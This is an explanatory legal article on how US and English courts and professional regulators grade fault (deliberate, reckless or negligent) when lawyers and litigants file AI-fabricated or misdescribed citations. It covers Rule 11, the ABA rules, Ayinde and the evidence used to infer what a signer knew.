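# Deliberate, reckless or negligent: how fault is assigned when false statements pass through AI tools

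## How false statements pass through AI tools, and what the three categories mean

People who write with AI tools sometimes file, publish or send false statements that the tools produced. Courts, professional regulators and employers then have to decide how much blame each person deserves. In legal terms, a person who lied acted deliberately, one who ran a risk they knew about acted recklessly, and one who was careless acted negligently. The category can determine whether the person gets a warning or loses a licence. The problem became widely known in June 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

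An AI-mediated falsehood is a false statement that an AI tool produced or passed on and that reached someone who might rely on it. Most begin as hallucinations, false output that an AI system presents as fact. The commentary *New sources of inaccuracy?* gives an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview cited an April Fool's satire about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were true. Google did not mean to mislead anyone. The software had no intent, so any blame has to fall on the people around the tool.

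### From the tool to the court

Suppose a trainee at a law firm asks a research tool for a decision holding that a landlord forfeits a deposit by returning it late. No court has held this, but the tool supplies a case, with a name, a volume and a page number. A colleague pastes the citation into a draft brief. A partner signs and files the brief, and a judge reads it.

The developer is the company that built the underlying AI model, and the deployer is the company that turned the model into a research product and sold it to law firms. The trainee is the user. The colleague, who reviewed the document or should have, is the reviewer. The partner is the signer, who vouches for the document by signing it or putting their name on it.

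Real paths can be shorter. In 2026 a senior prosecutor for England's Crown Prosecution Service relied on a non-existent case, and two High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to a report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Someone who finds a case this way may not have meant to use an AI tool. Other paths are longer. In some of the 114 American cases involving lawyers that Pfefferkorn reviewed in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, one firm had drafted the brief and a local firm had filed it.

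Everyone on the path had a chance to stop the false citation. The developer could have trained the model to decline when it had no answer. Models often don't decline. When Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions about what a court had held, most models tended to pick a wrong one even though "none of these" was an option. Demir cites earlier work that attributes this to training and testing, which reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The deployer could have been frank about this problem. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports on a comparison of legal-software vendors' past and current promises about hallucinations by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. He found that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

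The trainee could have asked a better question. A prompt that assumes a helpful case exists encourages the tool to produce one, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a tool can base its answer on a user's mistaken legal premise. The danger is greatest for people without lawyers, who tend to describe their claims in lay terms. The colleague and the partner had the easiest task, which was to check the citation, since anyone can look one up in a free database.

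Once a brief is filed, the work of checking its citations falls on people who never chose the AI tool. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes how unchecked citations shift this burden to opposing counsel, law clerks and judges. Some courts now expect opponents to help. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the court said it expects all parties to alert it to such errors. Judges are the last check, and they can fail too. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) counts American cases from the first seven months of 2026 and attributes four to judges.

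### Fabrication and inaccuracy

The trainee's citation is a fabrication, meaning a source, quotation, event or person that does not exist. An inaccuracy is a real source cited for something that isn't in it. In one filing that Liu and colleagues examined, from *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania decision for a rule it does not contain, about how precisely a plaintiff must identify defamatory words.

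Liu and colleagues sort false citations into five types. Two of these, non-existent cases and invented quotations, are fabrications. A third, the misstated holding, is simply an inaccuracy. The other two fall somewhere between fabrication and inaccuracy: a case name attached to another case's reference number, and a page number that leads to the wrong passage of the right case.

Typing a citation into a database exposes a fabrication within a minute, because either nothing comes up or something else does. An inaccuracy passes that test because, as Hicks explains, a lookup establishes that a case exists, but only a careful reading establishes that it supports the point. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* adds that a quick skim may reassure the reader, because the case often comes from a related area of law. An automated checker that Liu and colleagues built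 on GPT-5, a model from 2025, reliably caught non-existent cases but missed about a sixth of the misstated holdings and nearly half of the wrong page numbers. Its overall score implies that it also raised a great many false alarms.

Inaccuracies are already a large part of the known record. In October 2026, Demir found that 933 of 2,203 tracked court matters, or 42%, involved a real authority cited for a proposition it does not support. In February, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit observed that false quotations and false statements of law are now a common form of the problem (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Since inaccuracies are harder to notice, their true share is probably higher than 42%.

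An invented quotation can also turn into an unquoted false statement of law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from *Leiske v. Kidd*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in November 2026. A lawyer dealt with invented quotations by deleting the quotation marks, which removed the part that a search would expose but left the false propositions of law in the brief.

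A citation to a nonexistent case proves that the signer did not read the case. If the case is real but misdescribed, the signer may have read it hurriedly or interpreted it aggressively. Neither error shows the signer's state of mind, which the categories of fault mostly depend on.

### The ladder of fault

The clearest definitions come from criminal law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. Section 2.02 defines four levels of culpability. A person acts *purposely* when they consciously aim to engage in the conduct or cause its result. They act *knowingly* when they are aware of the relevant facts, or practically certain of the result. They act *recklessly* when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and *negligently* when they should have been aware of such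 a risk but were not.

For the lower two levels, the Code also requires a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. The civil standard for ordinary negligence is lower, covering any failure to take reasonable care. False filings seldom lead to criminal charges, so the civil sense is usually the relevant one. Deliberate falsehood covers the Code's top two levels because it includes both statements that someone knows to be false and statements made in order to deceive. Strict liability, which is responsibility for harm without proof of any fault, ranks below all four levels.

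Throughout the table, the partner signs the same brief containing the same invented case. The only difference is what she knew or had reason to believe when she signed.

| What the signer knew | Model Penal Code level | Category |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the case does not exist and wants the judge to rely on it | Purposely | Deliberate |
| She knows the case does not exist and files anyway, because the deadline is an hour away | Knowingly | Deliberate |
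| She strongly suspects that the case is invented and tells the trainee to stop searching, so that she never finds out | Treated as knowingly | Conscious avoidance |
| She knows that AI tools invent cases and that this one came from such a tool, thinks it is probably real, and does not look | Recklessly | Reckless |
| She assumes that the trainee found the case in a law library, and does not look | Negligently | Negligent |
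| A reputable legal database shows her the case as genuine | None | No fault; only strict liability would reach her |

*Gharavi v. Google*, a California case from January 2026, resembles the situation in the last row. A lawyer cited a non-existent Wisconsin prosecution that Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service, had reported. According to Charlotin's database, the court refused to impose sanctions because the conduct was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

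Conscious avoidance, also called wilful blindness, is the hardest to classify. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists is treated as knowing it, unless they actually believe otherwise. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court required that the person believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The second requirement separates the avoider from the reckless signer, who runs a risk but does nothing to keep herself ignorant. The argument for treating avoidance as knowledge is that anyone could otherwise escape the most serious category of fault by declining to look. Justice Kennedy, dissenting in *Global-Tech*, replied that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover it. The idea has been part of the AI cases from the start. The judge in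 *Mata* found bad faith on the basis of "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court" (quoted in Vaquill, 2026).

Courts use "recklessness" in two senses. Under the Code's subjective version, the person must actually have seen the risk. Under the objective version, it is enough that the risk was so obvious that they should have seen it. In English criminal law, the House of Lords adopted an objective test in 1981 and replaced it with a subjective one in 2003, in *R v G*, a case about two boys aged 11 and 12 who had set fire to some newspapers behind a shop without realising that the building might burn.

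A partner who knows that a citation came from an AI tool, but has never heard that such tools invent cases, is negligent at most under the subjective test. Under the objective test she may well be reckless, and this becomes more likely the longer the warnings have been in circulation. Recklessness is easier to prove under the objective test, and people gain nothing by staying ignorant. But the test blurs the difference between taking a risk and failing to notice one, which is what the words "reckless" and "negligent" are meant to distinguish.

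### The size of the record

Most of what is known about how often these cases occur comes from Charlotin's database. It lists decisions in which a judge or tribunal concluded, openly or by implication, that one side had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. According to figures Vaquill took from the database, it held 2,184 decisions worldwide on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 by 23 November.

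The number of cases grew very fast until this year. Langham counts 11 American cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to 27 July. Worldwide, cases rose from two or three a month before Charlotin began counting in spring 2025 to around five a day in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Since then the numbers seem to have fallen. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models.

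That decline may be partly due to delays in recording cases. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the database's total at 712 decisions in late December 2025. The November total, excluding 2026 cases, is 944, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions after the year had ended. He will presumably add cases to the recent quarters in the same way, and the drop from the first quarter to the third is only 86 cases.

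People without lawyers account for most of the entries. In the American part of the October data, Vaquill counted 885 entries for self-represented litigants and 587 involving lawyers. The gap is wider in Britain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of its 100 entries to litigants in person and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the American firms in her sample were solo practitioners or had no more than 25 lawyers.

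None of these figures is a rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text. The number must be large, though. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection cases. Against that background, Charlotin himself told Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered."

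The database cannot include a falsehood that nobody noticed, or one that the parties quietly corrected and no judge wrote about. It leans towards the United States, where court records are easier to get, and probably towards fabrications, which are easier to spot. An entry is also weaker evidence against a person than it looks. Lee warns that inclusion in the British tracker does not establish that anyone used AI, acted dishonestly or committed misconduct, and many of Charlotin's entries record nothing worse than a warning. Charlotin's table lists the court, the party, the tool, the type of error and the penalty, but not what the signer knew, which a reader can learn only from the decisions.

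## What courts and professional bodies must find before they punish

A signer's knowledge matters a great deal in some forums and hardly at all in others. The Colorado Supreme Court's *In the Matter of John R. Olsen* (2014), which did not involve AI, illustrates this. Olsen was suing a company for wages his client had supposedly lost after it dismissed her. The company sent him payroll records showing that she had been working elsewhere. When she claimed to have moved to Germany, Olsen declared under oath that she had. Her husband later testified that he had seen her that morning.

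A federal judge ordered Olsen to pay $25,000 for prolonging the litigation, finding that his conduct went beyond "mere objective unreasonableness". Colorado's disciplinary board then judged the same conduct under the state's professional rules and found that he had made frivolous arguments, since credible evidence plainly contradicted them. It did not find that he had knowingly offered false evidence or acted dishonestly, because it could establish only that he should have known his client was lying. The board suspended him for six months, but the state supreme court reduced this to a public censure, largely because he had been negligent.

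### Rule 11 and the reasonable inquiry

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is the main rule on false filings in civil cases in US federal trial courts. Anyone who signs or files a court paper certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a non-frivolous case for changing it. The rule also binds people without lawyers, though judges can consider their inexperience when deciding what was reasonable.

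Negligence is enough to breach Rule 11, because the test is objective. The judge asks what a reasonable person would have done before signing, so a sincere belief that the case exists is no defence. The committee that revised the rule in 1993 wrote that it wanted to eliminate any "empty-head pure-heart" justification for patently frivolous arguments. The partner who assumed that her trainee had found the landlord case in a library would breach the rule, because a reasonable lawyer would have looked it up.

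An opponent who wants sanctions must serve the motion and then wait 21 days, during which the signer can withdraw the paper and escape penalty. The judge may impose only a penalty sufficient to deter a repetition, though it can be severe. *Parade of Horribles*, a post on the Washington State legal blog NWSidebar, describes *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case from December 2025 in which three briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. Citing Rule 11 and Oregon's duty of candour, the judge struck out the briefs, fined the lead lawyer $15,500 and dismissed the plaintiffs' claims permanently.

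States have their own certification rules. In New York, anyone who signs a court filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its arguments are not frivolous. *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* (Rovini, 2026) describes how a New York appellate court applied this rule in *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier* to a lawyer and client who had cited at least 23 fabricated cases. The court treated fabricated authority as inherently meritless and therefore frivolous. Under that reasoning, a finding of frivolousness does not require proof that the lawyer knew the cases were fabricated.

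### When the judge acts unprompted

Often the judge or a clerk cannot find the cited case, and the opponent never files a motion. The judge can then issue a show-cause order, which requires the signer to explain why the court should not impose a penalty. The signer gets no 21-day grace period. The 1993 committee expected judges to use these orders mainly in situations "akin to a contempt of court". Federal appeals courts disagree about whether this remark raised the level of fault required for a penalty.

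The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held in *In re Pennie & Edmonds* (2003) that a judge acting unprompted must find bad faith before punishing a lawyer who had no chance to withdraw the filing. The judge in *Mata* therefore had to look for bad faith. The Fourth and Ninth Circuits require conduct "akin to contempt", which clearly means more than ordinary carelessness, but how much more is unclear. The First Circuit, in *Young v. City of Providence* (2005), rejected a bad-faith requirement and applied the ordinary objective test.

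Supporters of the higher standard argue that lawyers should be free to make doubtful arguments for their clients, and that a lawyer who cannot take back a mistake will be too cautious. But the text of Rule 11 sets the same standard of inquiry no matter who raises the problem. The worry about caution is also weak when a citation is fabricated, since no client benefits from a lawyer's freedom to cite cases that don't exist. It is stronger when a lawyer describes a real case inaccurately, because reading a case aggressively is ordinary advocacy.

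A federal judge in Boston can currently sanction a merely careless lawyer under Rule 11 on the judge's own initiative, but one in Manhattan generally cannot. The Manhattan judge can still refer the lawyer for discipline, as the Second Circuit did in *Park v. Kim* (2024) after a lawyer cited a case that ChatGPT had invented.

### Section 1927 and inherent power

Olsen paid his $25,000 under section 1927 of Title 28 of the US Code, which lets a court charge a lawyer for the extra costs of multiplying proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously". Simple carelessness is not enough. The Second and Third Circuits require bad faith, while the Tenth, which includes Colorado, accepts conduct that, viewed objectively, shows reckless disregard of the lawyer's duties to the court. The Sixth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits also accept conduct short of deliberate bad faith.

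The statute is about prolonging a case, so it fits what lawyers do after someone spots a false citation better than it fits the original filing. In November 2025, a federal judge in Colorado penalised a lawyer and her firm for how she behaved after being told that her filings might contain fake citations (Mealey's, 2025, *Lawyer, Firm Sanctioned $3,000, Must Pay Attorney Fees For Fake Cites, Conduct*).

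Federal courts also have inherent power to protect their own proceedings, which does not depend on any statute. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld the use of this power to make a businessman pay almost $1 million of his opponent's legal fees for bad-faith conduct. Courts generally require bad faith before they shift fees in this way. But in *Fink v. Gomez* (2001), the Ninth Circuit held that recklessness is enough when combined with another factor, such as frivolousness or an improper purpose. An argument that rests only on an invented case is frivolous, so a judge in that circuit may only need to find that the conduct was also reckless.

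### Appeals courts

The Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, rather than Rule 11, govern appeals. They require a brief to support its arguments with citations (Rule 28) and a lawyer to sign it (Rule 32(d)). Rule 46 lets the court suspend or disbar a lawyer from practice before it for "conduct unbecoming a member of the court's bar".

The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) explains in detail how these rules apply to AI. Mike Sethi signed an immigration brief that an unlicensed law graduate at his firm had drafted. The brief cited two cases that did not exist. When the problem surfaced, Sethi told the court that the citations were typographical errors. His colleague William Rounds repeated this at oral argument and denied three times that anyone had used AI before conceding that it was possible.

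The court treated the filing and the explanations separately. Sethi breached the filing rules by signing a brief whose citations he had not read. The breach did not depend on whether he knew they were false, or whether a machine or a person had produced them. The explanations fell under California's duty of candour, which prohibits only *knowing* falsehoods, so the court had to find actual knowledge. It inferred this from the circumstances, including that typing errors could not plausibly have produced the citations. It suspended both men for six months and fined them $2,500 each, and said the penalties were severe because of the repeated lack of candour.

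The order does not fully separate knowledge from recklessness. It describes the lawyers' statements as "knowingly or recklessly" false, although the candour rule covers only knowing falsehoods. A footnote suggests that unchecked use of tools known to be unreliable could fall under the ban on knowingly misquoting an authority. If other courts adopt that suggestion, a lawyer who recklessly signs a filing containing false quotations will have breached a rule written for knowing misquotation.

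Other appeals courts have punished lawyers without finding bad faith. *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions* (Bobb, 2026) compares two decisions from spring 2026. In *United States v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit took away a court-appointed defence lawyer's fees, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the Seventh Circuit only admonished the lawyer, whose few false citations had not affected the merits. The circuits differed over how much harm the errors had done, but agreed that negligence could be enough to justify punishment.

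### The professional rules

Courts punish misconduct in their own cases, while state disciplinary bodies decide whether someone may keep practising law. Most states base their rules on the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template published by the American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation.

A lawyer can break two of the rules without knowing that a statement is false. Rule 1.1 requires competence, including the thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the work, and an official comment extends this to understanding the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Rule 3.1 prohibits frivolous claims and arguments. The Colorado Supreme Court applies an objective test to Rule 3.1, and Olsen breached the rule under that test.

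Rule 3.3, the duty of candour, is much narrower. A lawyer must not *knowingly* make a false statement of fact or law to a court, and the rules define knowledge as actual knowledge, though it can be inferred from circumstances. *Mens Rea Standards in Lawyer Disciplinary Codes* (2010) contrasts this with Rule 8.2, on statements about the integrity of judges, which also covers reckless disregard for the truth. A lawyer who recklessly cites an invented decision to a court may therefore not breach Rule 3.3, even though recklessly accusing a judge of taking bribes would breach Rule 8.2.

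Rule 3.3 also requires lawyers to correct any false statement of material fact or law they have made. A lawyer who unknowingly cites a fabricated case breaches the rule once they learn that the case doesn't exist and keep quiet. More AI users probably breach this duty than the ban on lying.

Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require managers and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers (5.1) and non-lawyers (5.3) follow the professional rules, so a firm's partners can be at fault for having no system for checking AI output. A supervisor is personally responsible for someone else's breach only if they ordered it, knowingly ratified it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and failed to act. In 2012 the ABA changed the title of Rule 5.3 from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance", which makes the rule easier to apply to software.

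Rule 8.4(c) prohibits "dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation" and does not specify a state of mind. New York and Maryland require knowledge. Colorado accepts recklessness, following the Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Rader* (1992), which concerned an earlier version of the rule. Rader had assured a bank that his partner in a telemarketing business was reputable and that complaints about the business were being dealt with, but he neither controlled nor closely followed what the telemarketers did. The court held that negligence was not enough, but that a lawyer is culpable if he "recklessly stated as facts things of which he was ignorant", a description that would fit many unchecked AI citations.

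In July 2024 the ABA published Formal Opinion 512, its first ethics guidance on generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tools can and cannot do, though they do not have to become experts. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. Before filing anything in court, they must review the output, including its citations, and correct any errors. Managers must set clear policies on AI and make sure staff are trained.

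The opinion also warns that even an unintentional misstatement to a court can involve a misrepresentation under Rule 8.4(c). This is hard to reconcile with the decisions that require knowledge or recklessness. ABA opinions are advisory, so the courts' reading prevails in states with such decisions. That reading is also better, because "misrepresentation" appears in the rule alongside three words for deliberate deception, and Rules 1.1 and 3.1 already cover carelessness.

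### The ABA Standards and the missing category

After finding a breach, many disciplinary bodies turn to a separate document, the American Bar Association's *Standards for Imposing Lawyer Sanctions*. It asks them to consider the duty that the lawyer violated, the lawyer's mental state, the actual or potential injury, and any aggravating or mitigating factors. It recognises three mental states:

- *Intent* is "the conscious objective or purpose to accomplish a particular result".
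- *Knowledge* is conscious awareness of the nature or circumstances of the conduct, without that purpose.
- *Negligence* is failing to heed a substantial risk, in a way that departs from the care a reasonable lawyer would take.

Standard 6.1 sets a starting penalty for false statements to a court. North Dakota Courts' *Violations of Duties Owed to the Legal System* (2001) adopts it in the same words.

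| Mental state | Harm | Starting penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to deceive the court | Serious or potentially serious injury to a party, or a significant effect on the case | Disbarment |
| Knowledge that the material is false, with no attempt to correct it | Some injury or adverse effect, actual or potential | Suspension |
| Negligence in determining whether it is false | Some injury or adverse effect, actual or potential | Reprimand, which is public |
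| An isolated instance of neglect | Little or none | Admonition, which is private |

Proof of knowledge does not establish intent. The Colorado Supreme Court (2006) required separate proof of intent, by clear and convincing evidence, in the case of a lawyer who had shoplifted and then testified falsely under oath.

The Standards define knowledge and negligence but not recklessness. A lawyer who knows that AI tools invent cases, and files an invented case without checking it, isn't consciously aware that this particular case is false, so the definition of knowledge doesn't quite fit. The definition of negligence does fit, because it covers failing to heed a risk, whether the lawyer saw the risk and ignored it or never noticed it. Read literally, the Standards would therefore give a reckless lawyer the same starting penalty as a careless one.

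In *People v. Small* (1998), the Colorado Supreme Court held that recklessness counts as knowledge for disciplinary purposes, except where a lawyer has misappropriated someone else's property. The lawyer in that case had testified falsely in a small-claims case that his car was insured, either knowing this was untrue or with reckless disregard for whether it was. He argued that the Standards should treat recklessness as negligence, but the court disagreed. Suspension was therefore the starting point, though mitigating factors reduced the final penalty to a public censure.

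A reckless signer therefore gets a reprimand under one reading and a suspension under the other. Even in Colorado, the result depends on which label the disciplinary board chooses. Olsen kept repeating his client's story although he had payroll records that contradicted it, which looks much like closing his eyes to the facts. The board still called him negligent, and the supreme court accepted the finding.

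### Dishonesty and integrity in England and Wales

English professional discipline recognises recklessness as a category between deliberate and negligent fault. Barristers must not "knowingly or recklessly" mislead a court, and their regulator's guidance defines recklessness as indifference to the truth. An English barrister who cites a case without caring whether it exists therefore breaches a rule on misleading the court, while an American lawyer who does the same may not.

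Dishonesty is a separate and more serious finding. The test comes from *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), in which the professional gambler Phil Ivey sued a London casino for £7.7 million he had won by spotting tiny differences on the backs of the cards. The Supreme Court said a tribunal must first establish what the person actually knew or believed, then ask whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. It does not matter whether the person saw it as dishonest.

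A lawyer who cites an invented case is not dishonest if they sincerely believe it is real, even if that belief is unreasonable. But the more unreasonable the belief, the less likely it is that the lawyer really held it. A lawyer who cites a case knowing it is fake is dishonest, even if colleagues do the same. Dishonest solicitors can expect to be struck off unless the circumstances are exceptional.

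Lack of integrity falls between dishonesty and carelessness. In *Wingate v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that integrity is broader than honesty and that professionals must take more care over accuracy than the public does in daily conversation. In *Brett v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2014), the High Court found that a newspaper's lawyer had recklessly, rather than knowingly, allowed a court to be misled, and upheld the finding that he had not acted with integrity.

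### *Ayinde*

The leading English decision on AI citations is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, drafted a claim against a London council for failing to house a homeless man. She cited five cases that did not exist. One of them had the reference number of a real decision about a charity's business rates. When the council's solicitor asked for copies, Forey dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors" in a draft reply, which the law centre instructing her sent.

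The first judge, Mr Justice Ritchie, made a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay for expense they have caused by improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct. He ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. He could not determine whether Forey had used AI, but he found that she had put the cases in "not caring whether they existed or not", and he rejected her claim that she had copied one from her own list of authorities.

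Two senior judges then considered what else to do and listed the court's powers as public admonition, a costs order, a wasted costs order, striking out the case, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and referral to the police. They said admonition alone would rarely be enough. Police referral is for the most serious cases, in which someone deliberately puts false material before a court to interfere with justice. That is the crime of perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

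Contempt carries up to two years in prison and must be proved to the criminal standard. The person must know that the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true, so negligence is not enough. Lack of honest belief seems to cover extreme recklessness, since someone who doesn't care whether a case exists can hardly believe honestly that it does.

A court first asks whether someone may have committed contempt, and then whether to bring proceedings. The judges reasoned that Forey had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and lied about it in her witness statement. Either would be contempt, so she met the threshold. This reasoning leaves little room for a third possibility, that she had taken the cases from AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. Forey raised this in a late statement, but her lawyers did not directly argue it and offered no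 evidence for it. The 2026 incident involving the Crown Prosecution Service makes that explanation look more plausible now than it did then.

The court nevertheless decided against contempt proceedings, for five reasons:

- Summary proceedings could not easily settle the disputed facts.
- They could not examine possible failings by the people who had trained and supervised her.
- She had already faced public criticism and a referral to her regulator.
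- She was very junior, apparently out of her depth, and in difficult circumstances at work and at home.
- The court's main concern was to make sure that lawyers understood the consequences of not checking AI research.

It referred her to the regulator again and warned that its leniency was not a precedent.

The second case involved more false citations but less fault. In a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank, the court had received 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. The solicitor, Abid Hussain, had relied on his client's research, done with AI tools. The judges called this a "lamentable failure" but accepted that he had not realised the citations were false, partly because one of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge hearing the case, so a deliberate deception would have had no chance of working. His conduct did not meet the threshold for contempt,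 but the court referred him to his regulator.

### The standards side by side

| Forum | Rule | Fault required | Maximum consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal trial court | Rule 11, on an opponent's motion | Negligence | Whatever deters repetition, including the opponent's fees and dismissal of the case |
| US federal trial court | Rule 11, judge acting unprompted | Negligence (First Circuit); conduct "akin to contempt" (Fourth, Ninth); bad faith if there was no chance to withdraw (Second) | As above, but any money goes to the court |
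| US federal trial court | Section 1927 | Recklessness (Tenth Circuit); bad faith (Second, Third) | The extra costs and fees caused |
| US federal court | Inherent power | Usually bad faith; recklessness plus a further factor (Ninth Circuit) | Fees, dismissal or exclusion from practice in that court |
| US federal appeals court | Appellate and circuit rules on filing | Negligence | Disbarment from that court |
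| US state discipline | Model Rules 1.1 and 3.1 | Negligence | Usually a reprimand; more with aggravating factors |
| US state discipline | Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3 | Negligence in supervising; knowledge (or an order) to answer for another's breach | Depends on the supervisor's mental state and the harm |
| US state discipline | Model Rule 3.3 | Actual knowledge | Disbarment, if there was intent to deceive |
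| US state discipline | Model Rule 8.4(c) | Knowledge (New York, Maryland); recklessness (Colorado) | Disbarment |
| English court | Wasted costs | Negligence | The costs wasted |
| English Bar discipline | Duty not to mislead the court | Recklessness | Disbarment |
| English solicitors' discipline | Dishonesty under *Ivey* | Conduct dishonest by ordinary standards, given what the person believed | Striking off |
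| English court | Contempt | Knowledge, or no honest belief in the truth | Two years in prison |
| English criminal court | Perverting the course of justice | Deliberate falsehood, intended to interfere with justice | Life imprisonment |

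## Finding evidence of what a person knew

People accused of misleading a court rarely admit that they knew what they were doing, so the decision-maker has to infer it. In US lawyer discipline, the evidence usually has to be "clear and convincing", a standard stricter than the balance of probabilities but less strict than the criminal standard. Fourth Circuit judges applied it in *In re Nwaubani* (2026). Circumstantial evidence can meet this standard, as the Board of Immigration Appeals, the US Justice Department's appeal body for immigration cases, accepted in *Matter of Landers* (2025).

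When a person knew something also matters. A lawyer may not have known in March that a case was invented, but may have known in June, when she told the judge the citation was a typing error. Evidence of what she knew in June may prove little about what she knew in March.

### The error itself

The false statement is usually the only evidence at first, but the number and pattern of errors can show more than any single error. A typing mistake can explain one wrong page number. In *Tercero v. Sacramento Logistics USA* (2025), a lawyer whose side blamed "typographical errors" admitted mistakes in 14 of the 24 cases she had cited. Errors on that scale suggest that nobody checked the document, although they don't show whether the signer realised she was taking a risk.

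Some errors suggest that a person did not intend to deceive. Eric Nwaubani, the lawyer in the Fourth Circuit case, was appealing on behalf of a worker who alleged discrimination. He cited an invented Supreme Court decision for the claim that federal discrimination law does not cover temporary workers, and argued that his client was a temporary worker. The Fourth Circuit pointed out that this undermined his appeal. A lawyer who meant to deceive the judges would presumably have invented a decision that helped his client.

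### Drafts, searches and chat logs

A document's version history can show who inserted a citation, when, and whether they pasted it in together with the surrounding text. Metadata, the information that software stores about a file, might show that the partner in the landlord example first opened the brief four minutes before filing it. She can't have checked it carefully in that time, but she may have read an earlier printout. Her search history in a legal database could help show whether she checked the brief. If she looked up the landlord case, found nothing and filed anyway, it would be very hard to believe that she thought the case was real.

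Chat logs can be more revealing because people type their doubts into them. One of the lawyers in *Mata* produced screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and it told him that it was. The exchange supports his claim that he believed the case was real, but it also shows that he doubted it at some point, so the date of the message matters a great deal. A log also covers only one account, so a log with nothing incriminating in it does not rule out messages in a second tool or on a colleague's phone.

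Privilege may prevent logs from being disclosed. US law protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. It also protects "work product", the material that lawyers and parties prepare for litigation. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California treated prompts that lawyers had written while preparing a lawsuit as work product because they revealed the lawyers' thinking. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in Manhattan refused to protect a defendant's exchanges with the chatbot Claude because he had consulted it on his own initiative, Claude is not a lawyer, and its privacy terms gave him little reason to expect confidentiality.

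A lawyer's prompts may therefore be better protected than a client's. But professional rules allow lawyers to reveal confidential information when they reasonably need it to answer an accusation of misconduct. A lawyer who discloses only the helpful parts of a log will also struggle to withhold the rest.

Users can also delete chats. In federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) lets a judge presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only after finding that a party meant to deprive the other side of it. If someone routinely clears their chats and did so before anyone questioned the brief, the deletion probably isn't evidence of that intent. Deleting them after a show-cause order arrives looks much more like an attempt to hide evidence.

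### Warnings, notices and office policies

Most AI tools warn users that they can make mistakes. A warning proves that the information was available, but people stop noticing a line that appears under every answer. Official guidance has a similar limit. EOIR, the Justice Department office that runs the immigration courts, has told lawyers that professional conduct rules can apply to their use of AI. This guidance helps establish what a reasonable immigration lawyer should know. To prove what a particular lawyer knew, an investigator needs evidence connecting that lawyer to the guidance, such as an attendance list from a training session.

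A notice from an opponent is better evidence because it is addressed to one person and identifies the error. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff wrote in his reply that a government lawyer's filing contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented what cases had held, and the court agreed. After that reply, the lawyer had specific passages to check, whatever he had believed when he filed.

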